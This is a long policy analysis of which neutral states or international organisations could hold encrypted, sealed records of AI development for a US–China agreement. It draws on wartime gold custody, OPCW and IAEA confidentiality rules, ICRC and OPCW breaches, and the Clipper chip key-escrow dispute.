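Belgium's central bank entrusted about 200 tonnes of gold to the Bank of France before and during the German advance of 1940. A French warship carried the gold to Dakar in West Africa that June, and the French then moved it inland. It was far from any German army, but France had just signed an armistice, and the new Vichy government needed Germany's goodwill. That autumn, Vichy agreed to hand over the gold. The French sent it back across the Sahara by rail, road and river, and the last of it reached Germany in 1942.

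France was already at war with Germany when it accepted some of the gold, and it became Belgium's ally in May 1940, so it was not a neutral custodian. The case is still relevant to neutrals because they can also lose a war or change governments. The gold's remote location did not protect it, because the officials in charge still took orders from a government that Germany could coerce. An AI archive in a mountain bunker would have the same weakness if the ministry in the capital could order the staff to open the door.

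After the liberation, France gave Belgium an equivalent amount of its own gold. Nobody can compensate a state in this way for leaked records, because the rival keeps what it has learned. Encryption would limit the damage, but if one government held both the ciphertext and the key, a rival could get the records by coercing that government alone.

### Sealed papers on the chain reaction

In 1939 Frédéric Joliot-Curie, Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski were leading research in Paris on whether splitting uranium atoms could start a chain reaction. When war broke out, they stopped publishing and left a sealed note on the subject with the French Academy of Sciences, which had accepted such packets since 1735. According to the French science magazine Pour la Science (2013), authors sign their packets and may take them back, and they or their heirs may ask the Academy to open them.

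German troops entered Paris in June 1940 and took over Joliot-Curie's laboratory. The note stayed sealed throughout the four-year occupation and until the late 1940s. A paper seal could not have stopped an officer who wanted to read it, so the note probably survived because the Germans did not know it mattered. The Academy received more than 16,000 packets between 1735 and 1983, so a single one would have been easy to overlook. An archive set up by treaty could not go unnoticed in this way. Its address could be kept secret from the public, as in Luxembourg, but hardly from a rival whose inspectors had to check the seals.

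The physicists Halban and Kowarski escaped from France to England in 1940 with their papers. In 1941 the Royal Society in London took custody of further papers by them, on the components of a reactor and on making plutonium from uranium. Mills (2018) reports in *Nuclear secrets* that these were to stay sealed "until conditions allow" publication. The war ended in 1945, but the wax-sealed envelopes stayed locked away until 31 May 2007, when the physicist Brian Cox opened them for an anniversary.

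The Royal Society kept the secret for 66 years, long after the war that had justified it. The condition did not specify what event would end the secrecy or who had to decide. The French Academy kept another packet closed for nearly as long. The mathematician Wolfgang Doeblin deposited it in February 1940 while serving at the front and died a few months later. The Academy opened it only in 2000, with his brother's permission. Neither institution did anything wrong, but each held the papers for people on its own side, and no rival had a right to read them. An escrow custodian would have to be as discreet as these institutions and still open the records on time, even if the depositor objected.

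### What would make a state a good custodian?

Both sides have to accept the custodian when they sign, and they should have reason to think they will still accept it in a war. Its record in other people's wars is better evidence of this than its declarations of neutrality. A custodian that only stores ciphertext also needs less trust than one that hosts checks on AI development. Some of those checks would repeat part of the training in a data centre that all parties believe will not leak their information. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this a mutually trusted data centre and consider such infrastructure "a tall order".

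The custodian should also be hard to invade, blockade or sanction. This depends on who is fighting, because a country beyond one belligerent's reach may depend on the other for fuel or trade. The custodian also needs technical independence, because keeping the records with an American or Chinese cloud company would in effect give a belligerent's company access to them. The host can avoid this by running its own servers and stockpiling disks and spare parts. None of the states considered below makes the most advanced AI chips. Storing files does not require them, but checking the records by repeating a training run does, so that kind of check might have to take place elsewhere.

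Finally, a custodian should lose more by betraying a depositor than by refusing a threat. Suppose, with invented figures, that one belligerent threatens sanctions that would cost the host $5 billion unless it secretly hands over a copy of the ciphertext. If the other side found out, the host would lose $20 billion in business and diplomatic standing. If the probability of discovery is q, the host's expected loss from complying is q × $20 billion, which is less than $5 billion whenever q is below one quarter. Reputation therefore protects less well against secret copying than against a refusal to release the records after the war. Such a refusal is open, so the host would face the full penalty, whereas copying a file can leave no trace. Joint seals, and guards from both belligerents at the archive, would raise the chance of discovery and so increase the host's expected loss from complying.

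Which states would qualify depends on the war. In a war between the United States and China, Switzerland would be the most experienced candidate, and Chinese forces could hardly reach it. Its banks and diplomacy also depend on a reputation for discretion. But NATO members almost surround it, and its economy depends heavily on theirs. China would remember that Switzerland adopted Western sanctions under pressure in 2022, and that American intelligence once owned a trusted Swiss company. China might let Switzerland store the ciphertext but not hold the key.

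Luxembourg has the most relevant legal and technical experience. It also has a commercial reason to behave well. The explanatory memorandum to its agreement with Estonia presents the data centre as part of a strategy to make Luxembourg a European centre of digital trust. But Luxembourg is a NATO member with a tiny army and could do little if its allies demanded access, so China would be unwise to accept it as the only custodian. It could be useful as one of several custodians, or its agreement with Estonia could be a model for the contract that a more neutral host would sign.

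Singapore trades heavily with both the United States and China, and it hosted the 2018 summit between Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un. It has good data centres, and its economy depends on reliable contracts, so it would suffer badly if it broke one. But it lies beside one of the world's busiest straits, close to where an American–Chinese war might be fought, and it depends on imports and undersea cables. American warships use its naval base, and in 2022 it imposed its own sanctions on Russia. Its government may well deal fairly with both sides, but a blockade or a missile could make the archive inaccessible.

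Brazil is large, far from the likely fighting and on working terms with both the United States and China. China is its biggest trading partner, and its ties with Washington are long-standing. But it has less custody business to lose than Switzerland or Luxembourg, and it relies heavily on foreign cloud companies. In 2025 the United States put a 50 per cent tariff on many Brazilian goods, partly in protest at the prosecution of the former president Jair Bolsonaro, and Brazil's supreme court convicted him anyway. One case is weak evidence of how Brazil would act in a world war, but a custodian would similarly have to follow an agreed legal procedure under pressure from a great power. This makes Brazil a better candidate than its small part in the history of neutrality would suggest, though it would first need to build a state-run archive.

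## Could an international organisation hold them?

An international organisation answers to many governments, so no single one can order its staff to release the records, as Vichy did with the Belgian gold. International law also protects its archives from the host country. But an organisation has no territory or army and depends on its members for money, and its two largest contributors might be the ones at war.

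### Immunity without an army

A 1946 convention, reproduced in Refworld's *Privileges And Immunities of The United Nations*, makes the UN's premises inviolable and forbids governments to search, requisition or confiscate its property anywhere. It also protects the UN's archives and all documents "belonging to it or held by it". The words "held by it" matter for escrow because deposited records would still belong to the depositor. Estonia had to negotiate comparable protection with Luxembourg clause by clause, but the UN already has it in every state that joined the convention, including the United States and China. The IAEA and the chemical weapons organisation have separate agreements on similar terms.

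The convention's drafters did not have data centres in mind. Its wording would seem to cover files the UN stored with a commercial cloud company, but the company might still give its own government a copy before the UN's lawyers knew. Like a neutral host, the organisation would have to run its own servers.

Immunity also depends on armed people respecting it. In August 2024 the Houthi authorities in Sanaa, the capital of Yemen, forced local staff of the UN human rights office to give up documents, vehicles and the keys to the building. The UN protested but had no force to send. An organisation relies on its host country for physical protection, so most of the doubts about neutral states apply to international organisations too. The IAEA and the Red Cross are based in neutral countries, in Vienna and Geneva, but the chemical weapons organisation is in The Hague, and China would take into account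 that the Netherlands is a NATO member.

The organisation's mandate and staff are harder for a state to match. A treaty can define which records the organisation must keep and when it must open them, and the treaty stays the same when the host country's government changes. The UN Charter forbids UN staff to take instructions from any government. An archive could put an American and a Chinese engineer on every shift, so that neither could touch the servers without the other watching.

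Funding is a weak point. The United States is charged about 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget and China about 20 per cent, and both have at times paid late. Two governments at war would have more urgent things to spend money on than an archive that might incriminate them, so they would have to pay for the archive's whole expected life when they signed the agreement.

### How a deposit would pass through the OPCW

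The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies that its members, nearly every country in the world, have given up chemical weapons. It sees industrial and military secrets in the process, and its policy for handling them is nearly 70 pages long (OPCW, 2017). Suppose a state deposited an encrypted training log under this policy.

An official representative of the state the log covers would have to deliver it, and the registry would record who delivered it and when. The state would choose one of three grades of secrecy. The top grade, "highly protected", covers information whose disclosure would seriously damage national security or commercial secrecy. If the state failed to choose, the director general would assign a provisional grade and ask the state to confirm it. Staff also have to examine whatever arrives for confidential content. They could not do this with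 ciphertext, so an archive would have to put every deposit in the top grade.

The log then goes into secure storage, under a code that hides which facility it came from. Anyone who wants to copy a top-grade file normally needs a senior colleague's consent, and every copy gets a number. The secretariat also records who has had access to the file, with the date and time. A determined insider could get round these rules, but investigators could use the records to begin tracing a leak.

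The treaty regulates the OPCW's staff through its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. Every job description must specify what confidential information the employee may see. The secretariat must notify a state at least 30 days before it clears an employee to read confidential information about that state. Employees sign secrecy agreements that run for five years after they leave, although their duty of secrecy never expires. The director general can punish an employee who leaks and, in serious cases, lift the employee's immunity from prosecution. But the organisation accepts no liability, so under the same rule a state whose model leaked could claim nothing from its custodian.

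After the war, the inspecting state might ask to read the log. The OPCW routinely sends its members some information about one another, such as annual declarations, because they need it to judge whether the others comply. For more specific files, the director general must confirm that the inspecting state needs the information and get the agreement of the state the information concerns, so a recorded state that had cheated could refuse.

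Different rules cover release outside the organisation, for instance to the UN Security Council. The director general drafts a proposal and asks for the written consent of the state concerned, which may not refuse in order to escape its treaty obligations. If the state consents, the release can go ahead. Otherwise, the 41-member Executive Council or the full conference of members must decide, and no member has a veto in either. The proposal can restrict recipients to viewing the documents on a screen during a meeting, or require them to return the documents by a set date.

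An AI archive could copy most of the OPCW's rules on receipt, storage and clearance, but it would have to drop the requirement for consent at the time of the request. Both states would instead have to consent in advance, by accepting a release condition when they signed. A council vote would also work badly for two rivals, because a council of two could deadlock and a larger one would leave the decision to their allies.

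### How other organisations keep files

The IAEA's rules are older and shorter. Under its safeguards system of 1965–68, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), inspectors may share secrets only with the director general and authorised colleagues. The agency's governing board may receive specific information about a state only as far as safeguards work requires. The agency may publish more than summary lists only if the board decides to and every state directly concerned agrees. Information that reaches the board is hard to keep secret. For example, its 35 governments receive regular reports on Iran, and journalists often obtain them the same day.

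Under the same rules, states keep their own accounting and operating records and need to retain them for only two years. A party to an AI agreement with a similar rule could lawfully destroy its evidence before a long war ended. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, considers a more modest deposit, in which AI developers or data centre operators would confidentially send a central authority lists of their chips and other hardware, much as states send the IAEA lists of nuclear material. Such lists would be far less dangerous to hold than a checkpoint. Krawec rates the idea's feasibility as low at present because no such authority exists.

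The International Committee of the Red Cross has more experience of holding information during a war. In 1914 it opened an agency in Geneva to trace prisoners of war. The warring states sent it lists of the prisoners they held, and its staff copied the names onto millions of index cards and answered enquiries from families on the other side. Governments cooperated partly because each could expect news of its own soldiers only if it supplied news of the enemy's. In the Second World War, Germany and the Soviet Union exchanged almost no such lists, and the agency could do little for prisoners on that front. Two states that deposited sealed records would have a similar mutual interest, but neither would benefit until after the war, and the records would be far more sensitive than a soldier's name.

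For more than half a century the ICRC also managed an archive at Bad Arolsen in Germany, which holds files on about 17.5 million victims of Nazi persecution. The archive answered enquiries from survivors and relatives but did not admit historians. In May 2006, 61 years after the Nazi regime fell, the 11 governments that supervised the archive agreed to let researchers in. Although these governments were on friendly terms, researchers had to wait another 18 months until all 11 had ratified the change.

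The UN's archive of evidence on Syria comes closest to releasing files over the objections of the government they concern. In 2014 Russia and China vetoed a proposal to refer Syria to the International Criminal Court. In 2016 the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, set up the archive, the International, Impartial and Independent Mechanism, in Geneva. It collects and preserves evidence of serious crimes and shares it with prosecutors in other countries, provided that their courts meet human rights standards and the source of the material agrees. The accused government has no say. But Bashar al-Assad's government refused to let the staff into Syria, so until it fell in 2024 they had to rely on evidence that others had carried out of the country or collected abroad.

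A UN team that gathered evidence of the Islamic State's crimes worked in Iraq with the government's consent. It withheld some evidence from Iraq, partly because Iraqi courts impose the death penalty. The team had to close in September 2024, before its work was finished, because Iraq wanted it to leave. An escrow agreement would therefore have to prevent either party from ending the custodian's mandate alone.

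### Break-ins and leaks

On 9 November 2021, hackers entered the ICRC's network through a flaw in a login module. The ICRC (2022) admitted that it had not installed in time an available patch that would have stopped them. The hackers then posed as legitimate users and administrators, which let them read data that the ICRC had encrypted. A security contractor noticed something odd, and on 18 January 2022, 70 days after the break-in, the ICRC established that the hackers had reached the personal data of more than 515,000 people, including detainees, missing people and their families. The ICRC has to presume that the hackers copied this data.

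At least 60 national societies had supplied the data, according to the ICRC's *Sophisticated cyber-attack targets Red Cross Red Crescent data on 500,000 people* (2022). The French Red Cross's *Cyber security incident and data breach affecting data hosted by ICRC servers* (2022) says the breach occurred at one of the ICRC's outside data centre providers. The Soufan Center, a New York research institute, thought the hackers might be working for a state (*Cyber Attack on ICRC Jeopardizes Vast Personal Data*, 2022), but the ICRC said it could not tell who they were.

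The fault was in the ICRC's security, so it added two-factor authentication and better detection software, and brought in outside testers before it put the system back online. It could not have kept the files sealed, because its staff needed to read them every day to reunite families. The administrators of an escrow archive would not need to read the records, so they would never have to hold the key.

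In April 2018 four Russian military intelligence officers parked a hired car next to the headquarters of the OPCW, with equipment in the boot for breaking into its wireless network. The organisation was then examining the nerve agent used against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England, and a suspected chemical attack by Russia's ally Syria in the town of Douma. Dutch military intelligence caught the officers before they broke in, and the Netherlands expelled them. Russia denied the operation. Member states later paid into a special fund for the OPCW's cyber and physical security.

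The OPCW was protected mainly by a capable host country, the Netherlands. But a host allied with one side may watch the other side's spies more closely than its ally's. The Dutch caught Russian spies, but it is hard to know whether they would have caught American ones, or announced it if they had.

Staff can also leak confidential material. From 2019, internal documents questioning the OPCW's findings on Douma appeared online. Investigators concluded that two former inspectors had broken their duty of confidentiality. The inspectors' defenders said the organisation had suppressed legitimate doubts, but the OPCW stood by its findings. People who believe their employer is hiding the truth may ignore a secrecy agreement, and custodians of AI records might well come to believe this if they could read the files.

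### The UN inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The commission had little equipment and few employees of its own. Governments lent it experts and kept paying their salaries. The United States also supplied surveillance flights and helped it eavesdrop on Iraqi officials who were hiding weapons.

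In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM as cover for its own spying. Technicians installing relay equipment for the commission's remote cameras had hidden devices in it that intercepted Iraqi military communications. According to these reports, the commission's leaders did not know. Iraq had long complained that the inspectors were spies, which turned out to be partly true. The inspectors had left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and UNSCOM never went back.

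Poor governance made it easy for the United States to take advantage of UNSCOM, because an inspectorate that borrows its staff and equipment cannot know whom they serve. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with UNMOVIC, whose staff were UN employees paid out of Iraqi oil revenue. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them any in return. Iraq still kept his inspectors out until November 2002. An AI archive should adopt UNMOVIC's rules from the start and refuse even free servers from a party to the agreement.

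A great power can also pressure the head of an organisation. In April 2002 the United States campaigned to remove José Bustani, the Brazilian director general of the OPCW, whom it accused of mismanagement. Bustani said Washington objected to his efforts to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty. Members dismissed him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. An international labour tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him damages, but he did not get his job back. The head of any custodian organisation should have a fixed term that the parties cannot cut short in wartime.

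### The Czechoslovak gold

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), founded in Basel in 1930, is a bank for central banks. Its charter protected deposits from seizure in peace and war. Czechoslovakia entrusted it with about 23 tonnes of gold, which the BIS kept in its own account at the Bank of England.

German troops occupied Prague on 15 March 1939. Three days later, German officials made the directors of the Czechoslovak central bank sign an order to transfer the gold to the Reichsbank, Germany's central bank. The BIS carried out the order within days. Everyone knew that Germany controlled Prague, but the order bore the right signatures and the BIS's managers saw no legal ground for refusing it. The governor of the Bank of France wanted to stop the transfer, but his British counterpart, Montagu Norman, would not intervene.

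The directors had to sign a second order, for about 27 tonnes that Czechoslovakia held at the Bank of England in its own name. The British government had frozen Czechoslovak assets, so the transfer failed and this gold survived under national control, unlike the gold in international custody, which was lost.

The fault was in the BIS's governance, which had no rule for a depositor acting under duress. Its immunity from seizure did not protect against an instruction from the owner. An army that captured the right ministry could likewise obtain a valid signature for an AI archive. Banning wartime withdrawals would not be enough, because the signature might authorise someone to open the records. The custodian should therefore refuse any new instruction from a single party during a war.

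The BIS became more careful and, unlike Sweden, refused to transfer the Baltic states' gold to Moscow in 1940. It returned the gold after the states regained independence. But it accepted gold from Germany during the war, some of it looted. In 1944 the Bretton Woods conference, which designed the post-war monetary system, recommended closing the BIS, but governments never did.

### What past treaties suggest for the United States and China

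*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, compares who carried out inspections under 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. It uses records of 99 verification mechanisms from a database kept by researchers at Uppsala University in Sweden. In bilateral treaties, states inspected each other 95 per cent of the time, and institutions supplied the inspectors 4.9 per cent of the time. In multilateral treaties, institutions supplied them 47.4 per cent of the time.

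These percentages are probably shares of mechanisms, not treaties. They would fit a total of 99 mechanisms if 58 of 61 bilateral ones relied on the parties' own inspectors and 18 of 38 multilateral ones relied on an institution's. A long treaty contains several mechanisms, so a few American–Soviet agreements may account for much of the bilateral figure.

Those agreements also had the strongest verification. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the depth of inspectors' access and whether inspections were automatic. The three highest scores went to treaties between Washington and Moscow: START I with 58.69, New START with 56.84 and the INF treaty on intermediate-range missiles with 53.74. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate, scored 18.82. The exact scores depend on weights the researchers chose.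 The researchers attribute the gap to politics, since each superpower had both a reason and the means to demand strict inspection of the other.

A US–China agreement would therefore follow precedent if the two states inspected each other without creating a secretariat. But their inspectors would have to leave when a war began, so the two governments could inspect each other in peacetime and use an organisation only to hold the sealed records.

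That division would also make staffing easier. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An organisation that had to judge AI models would struggle to recruit such engineers, but guarding ciphertext would mostly require security staff, archivists and competent system administrators.

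The case for an institution grows stronger as more states join. If every party inspects every other, n parties need n(n − 1) sets of inspections, so two states need 2 and ten need 90. The Iran nuclear deal of 2015, which used IAEA inspectors, scored 48.82 in Wan and colleagues' ranking, so an institution can run a demanding system when enough powerful states want one. The deal's later collapse shows how much the system depended on those states' continued support.

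### A new body or an existing one?

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new AI organisation modelled on the OPCW and advise against giving the IAEA extra duties. Their proposal is for a full inspectorate, with continuous monitoring and visits to data centres. An archive is a much smaller task, and an existing organisation would already have immunities and staff rules.

None of the existing candidates fits well, though. The UN Secretariat has the strongest legal position, but the United States and China can each veto the appointment of its head. The IAEA has long experience of sealing things, but a quarrel over AI records could damage its nuclear inspections, and Iran already accuses it of helping its enemies. The OPCW's rules are the most useful, but it is based in a NATO country. The ICRC would probably refuse, because handing one belligerent's records to another would put its access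 to prisoners at risk. Governments grant that access because they trust it not to testify against them.

A new organisation could have the right rules from the beginning, including advance consent to release and a ban on withdrawals, but it might never open. In the 1990s governments began negotiating an inspectorate for the Biological Weapons Convention. *Article IV* (Pearson and Sims, 2000) examined its draft confidentiality rules, which resembled the OPCW's. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, and nobody created the organisation. Domestic politics usually decides whether an agreement holds, according to an analysis by the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), the Uppsala institute that keeps the treaty database. A new organisation would need two legislatures to approve it and keep funding it.

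The two governments could instead attach a small archive, with its own budget, machines and rules, to an existing organisation. The IAEA has already done something like this with uranium. Since 2019 it has kept a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan, which a member state can buy if its normal supply fails and it meets conditions the board set in advance. Donors gave about $150 million before the store opened, enough to run it for roughly 20 years, so it does not depend on annual contributions. The reserve is an imperfect precedent, though, because the IAEA owns the fuel, could replace it if it were lost, and has not yet had to release any against a great power's wishes.

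The parties would still need to monitor the host and the organisation. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* acknowledges that it may be hard to find a third party that everyone trusts. One of its suggestions is a neutral data centre that the parties build and physically secure together. An archive could work the same way, with the organisation providing the immunity and the administrators. In a war between the United States and China, the American and Chinese guards would be enemy soldiers, and the host would have to agree in advance to let both stay.

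## What did the Clipper chip dispute show about escrow?

A custodian that holds only part of a key cannot open the records alone, however hard a government presses it. In April 1993 the US government announced a plan to split keys this way for every telephone that used its new encryption device, the Clipper chip. Cryptographers, companies and civil liberties groups attacked the plan, and hardly anyone outside the government bought the phones. Few escrow schemes have drawn so much public criticism from experts, so the dispute is a good place to look for weaknesses that an AI archive might share.

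Encryption was becoming cheap enough for ordinary phones, and the government feared that police with a court order would soon be unable to understand the calls they tapped. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) offered callers a cipher stronger than many on the market, on condition that officials with legal authority could obtain the key to any phone that used it.

### How the chip and its keys worked

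*Key Escrowing Today*, by Dorothy Denning and Miles Smid, described the working system in September 1994. Smid managed the programme at the government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, was one of five outside experts the government invited to review it.

Every chip contained the same secret cipher, Skipjack, from the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying service. Each chip also had its own serial number and permanent 80-bit key. When two people made a call, their phones agreed on a temporary key and used it to encrypt the conversation. Each phone also sent a short block of data containing its serial number and a copy of the temporary key encrypted under its permanent key. An outer layer of encryption, under a key common to all the chips, hid both from ordinary eavesdroppers.

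Police who tapped the line could remove the outer layer with a special computer and read the serial number. To decrypt the call, they also needed the permanent key, which the government kept in two parts. The White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994) announced the two custodians, NIST and an office of the Treasury Department, which each held one part. The police sent both custodians a certificate stating the legal authority for the wiretap, its duration and the phone's serial number, and a government lawyer confirmed that the wiretap was authorised. Two officers from each custodian then carried its part on disk to the listening post. The computer there combined the parts, recovered the temporary key and decrypted the call. When the authorisation ran out, the police had to erase the permanent key and confirm to both custodians that they had done so.

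Each custodian kept four copies of its part, two in each of two safes, and each safe took two people to open. The disks travelled in numbered packages that would show any tampering.

### Splitting a key with exclusive-or

Cryptographers call each part of a split key a share. Clipper's two shares came from an operation called exclusive-or, which compares two binary digits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Here is the split for a key of eight digits instead of 80:

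| | |
|---|---|
| Key | 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 |
| NIST's share (random digits) | 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 0 |
| Treasury's share (key exclusive-or NIST's share) | 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 |

To rebuild the key, the computer compares the two shares digit by digit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. The first digits are 0 and 1, so the key's first digit is 1. The second digits are both 1, so the key's second digit is 0. Repeating this for every digit recovers the original key.

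NIST's share reveals nothing about the key because it consists of random digits unrelated to the key. The Treasury's share reveals nothing either. An eight-digit binary key has 256 possible values, and each could have produced the Treasury's share with exactly one random string. Those strings were all equally likely, so the share gives no reason to prefer one key to another. With the real 80-digit keys, a thief who stole one share would still have to try up to 2^80 keys, about 1.2 × 10^24. If the government had cut each key in half, a thief with one half would have had to try only 2^40 values for the other, about a trillion, which was already practical in the mid-1990s.

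The method works for any number of custodians, but it needs every share. If one is lost, the key can't be rebuilt, which is why NIST and the Treasury kept so many copies. A custodian could also sabotage the key by changing one digit of its share. This would make the same digit of the rebuilt key wrong, and the calculation would not show who was responsible.

Someone also has to create the key before it can be split. Cryptographers call that party the dealer. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) required each share to be generated independently. In practice, according to Denning and Smid, a single workstation generated the whole key and computed both shares, using random numbers that the two custodians had brought on disk. Officers from both custodians had to be in the room. If one left, everyone had to leave,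 and both custodians had to be present to unlock the door again. At the end, the officers ran a program that erased the keys from the workstation.

The split therefore protected a key only after it left that workstation. If someone had rigged the machine to keep a copy of every key, the custodians could have followed all their rules without noticing.

### The case for Clipper

The government maintained that Clipper gave the police no new powers, since they would still need legal authority for every wiretap. Nobody had to buy the chip. In 1993 the White House left open whether it would restrict other strong encryption, endorsing neither a ban nor a right of every American to "an unbreakable commercial encryption product". In February 1994 it said it did not intend to restrict encryption inside the United States.

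Denning (1994) made the fullest public defence of Clipper. In *Testimony Before the Subcommittee on Technology, Environment, and Aviation*, she warned Congress that without wiretaps society could suffer severe economic and human losses from organised crime and terrorism. She also thought Clipper would make callers' conversations more private. Most phone calls then had no encryption, so anyone with access to the line could listen, including a police officer without a warrant. With Clipper, that officer would also have to deceive or corrupt both custodians.

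Denning argued that the custodians' rules prevented any one person, or any two people from the same organisation, from compromising a key. The logs covered each key from creation to deletion, so an auditor could discover whether the police had used it outside the authorised period. Some critics wanted the custodians to release only the temporary key for each call, because a permanent key would open every call the phone ever made. Denning replied that a single investigation could involve hundreds of calls a day, and that requesting each key separately would cripple it.

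She also defended keeping the cipher, Skipjack, secret. If the government published it, anyone could build a phone that used it without depositing keys, and criminals would have the NSA's cipher. The five reviewers had found no significant risk that anyone could break it by a shortcut. Skipjack's keys were 24 bits longer than those of the older government cipher, DES, so trying every key would take 2^24 times as much work. She calculated that if the cost of computing halved every 18 months, breaking Skipjack this way would cost as much after 24 × 1.5 = 36 years as breaking DES did in 1994.

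Her last argument was that the government could reverse the policy. If escrow failed to protect the keys, the custodians could destroy them, and callers would still have strong encryption. It would be much harder to introduce escrow after people had become used to encryption without it.

This would also work for AI records. With an exclusive-or split, the staff at a single site could make every copy of the ciphertext useless by destroying their share if an enemy army were approaching. But a state that had cheated would want its own records unreadable, and it would need to persuade only one custodian that the danger was real.

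### What the critics objected to

NIST received comments from 22 government bodies, 22 industry organisations and 276 individuals, and published a summary with its replies. Nearly all the comments from industry and individuals were hostile. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, collected and forwarded 225 of them, so the numbers partly reflect a campaign.

Ten industry organisations and 199 individuals feared for people's rights, and some of them said the government could not be an independent custodian. NIST answered that the technical benefits did not depend on who the custodians were. That was true of the cipher, but it did not answer the objection. The two custodians, NIST and the Treasury, both answered to the president. The attorney general chose them and set the procedures for releasing keys, her department audited the releases, and the FBI was to be the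 first user. Splitting each key by exclusive-or protected callers against a corrupt official in one office, but not against a government that gave both offices the same order.

Fifteen industry organisations and 193 individuals were troubled that the cipher, Skipjack, was secret. Outsiders could not test it and had to trust five reviewers the government had picked. Denning accepted that publishing it would have increased public trust. The NSA published Skipjack in 1998, but by then it mattered little. Many critics also complained that the government had asked for comments before saying who the custodians would be or how they would work.

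A foreign company had even less reason to buy a phone whose key was held in Washington. Ten of the comments predicted that other countries would not accept the technology while the cipher was secret, and 36 said the standard would make American companies less competitive in foreign markets. In the statement that promised easier exports for Clipper products, the White House also said it would keep restricting exports of the most sophisticated encryption devices, partly to preserve its "foreign intelligence gathering capability". Foreign customers could reasonably conclude that the government was willing to export Clipper phones because it could decrypt their calls.

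One industry organisation pointed out that whoever obtained a phone's permanent key could decrypt everything the phone had ever sent or would send. NIST replied that future chips might prevent this. NIST also conceded that the chip did not enforce two-party control, which depended on the officers following their procedures. Twenty individuals and one industry organisation doubted that criminals would use a phone whose calls the police could decrypt.

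The scheme had failed by 1996 because buyers rejected it. The only significant buyer of the phones was the Justice Department. No theft from the custodians' safes has come to light, and as of September 1994 they had not released any keys for a real investigation, so Clipper is little evidence of how well such custodians perform. Buyers were asked to accept a risk so that somebody else could listen to their calls, and they got nothing they couldn't get from a phone without escrow. Two states that deposit records with each other's consent would at least both gain something.

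### Why a deposit has to be checkable

In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could bypass Clipper's escrow and still use its encryption. The custodians could not prevent this, however well they guarded their safes.

In an AI agreement, the recorded state would encrypt its own records, so it would be the dealer and know the key from the start. It could deposit random noise or hand out shares that do not combine into a working key. If nobody checked, the inspecting state would find out only after the war, when the recorded state could blame a damaged disk or a careless custodian.

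The two states could test the deposits in peacetime. Suppose inspectors open 20 deposits chosen at random from a large archive and compare them with the published commitments. If one deposit in ten is false, the chance that all 20 are genuine is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent, so the inspectors would find a false one about 88 per cent of the time. If only one in a hundred is false, they would find one only about 18 per cent of the time. A state that wanted to hide a single training run might accept those odds, so the inspectors would do better to concentrate on the largest runs. Nobody could test deposits made during the war unless the custodians could check them without opening them.

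### The reports of 1997 and 2015

After Clipper, the government tried a gentler approach, offering favourable export terms to companies that built escrow, which it now called key recovery, into their products. Eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Blaze, published a report on the dangers in 1997 and a new edition in 1998. In *The Risks Of "Key Recovery," "Key Escrow," And "Trusted Third-Party" Encryption*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (1998) concentrated on the technical risks and costs and left others to judge the benefits to the police.

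They traced most of the trouble to three government demands. Access had to be secret, so the data's owner could not know that someone had used the key. That ruled out the openness and auditing that companies rely on to catch fraud. The system also had to cover all encryption, whether or not users benefited. And the police wanted the decrypted data almost at once, at any hour.

A system that meets these demands must keep highly sensitive keys available for years. It must also connect many police forces to many key centres over a network, and each connection gives attackers another way in. Insiders can abuse their access or sell it. The researchers thought a global system might cost billions of dollars and was far beyond what engineers then knew how to build securely. They argued that splitting the keys among several holders would not remove these difficulties, because they came from the demands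 and not from a particular design.

Their conclusion about smaller systems is more encouraging for an AI archive. They wrote that it was "not difficult" to build a small system that recovers data under agreed rules, and that many organisations already did so. A company that encrypts its archive might keep a spare key in a bank's safe deposit box. This is cheap and secure, but useless to police who want the data within hours. Denning and Smid give two hours from a valid request as the goal for Clipper's final version.

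The US government gave up its push for key escrow in 2000. Fifteen years later, the FBI's director, James Comey, and the British prime minister, David Cameron, renewed the call for access to encrypted data. In *Keys Under Doormats*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015) replied that such access would now do more damage than before. Modern messaging systems often delete each key immediately after use, so an intruder cannot read earlier messages. Guaranteed access would force engineers to give up that protection. Hundreds of thousands of developers would have to add complicated new features, which nobody could test openly because the access was meant to be secret. It was also unclear which governments would get keys, or who would decide.

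The 2015 report had more evidence about attacks on central stores. Hackers had just stolen data from the US Office of Personnel Management, which looked after data for many federal agencies. Chinese agents had earlier broken into Google's database of surveillance targets, presumably to learn which of their own people the Americans were watching. In 2024 the FBI said that hackers linked to China had stolen information about court-ordered surveillance from American telephone companies. These thefts show that central stores attract attackers, but none of the stores used split keys kept offline, so they don't show how well an AI archive would resist an attack.

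The researchers also noted the FBI's 1992 warning that within three years no more than 40 per cent of wiretaps might be intelligible. That did not happen, even though few people used Clipper.

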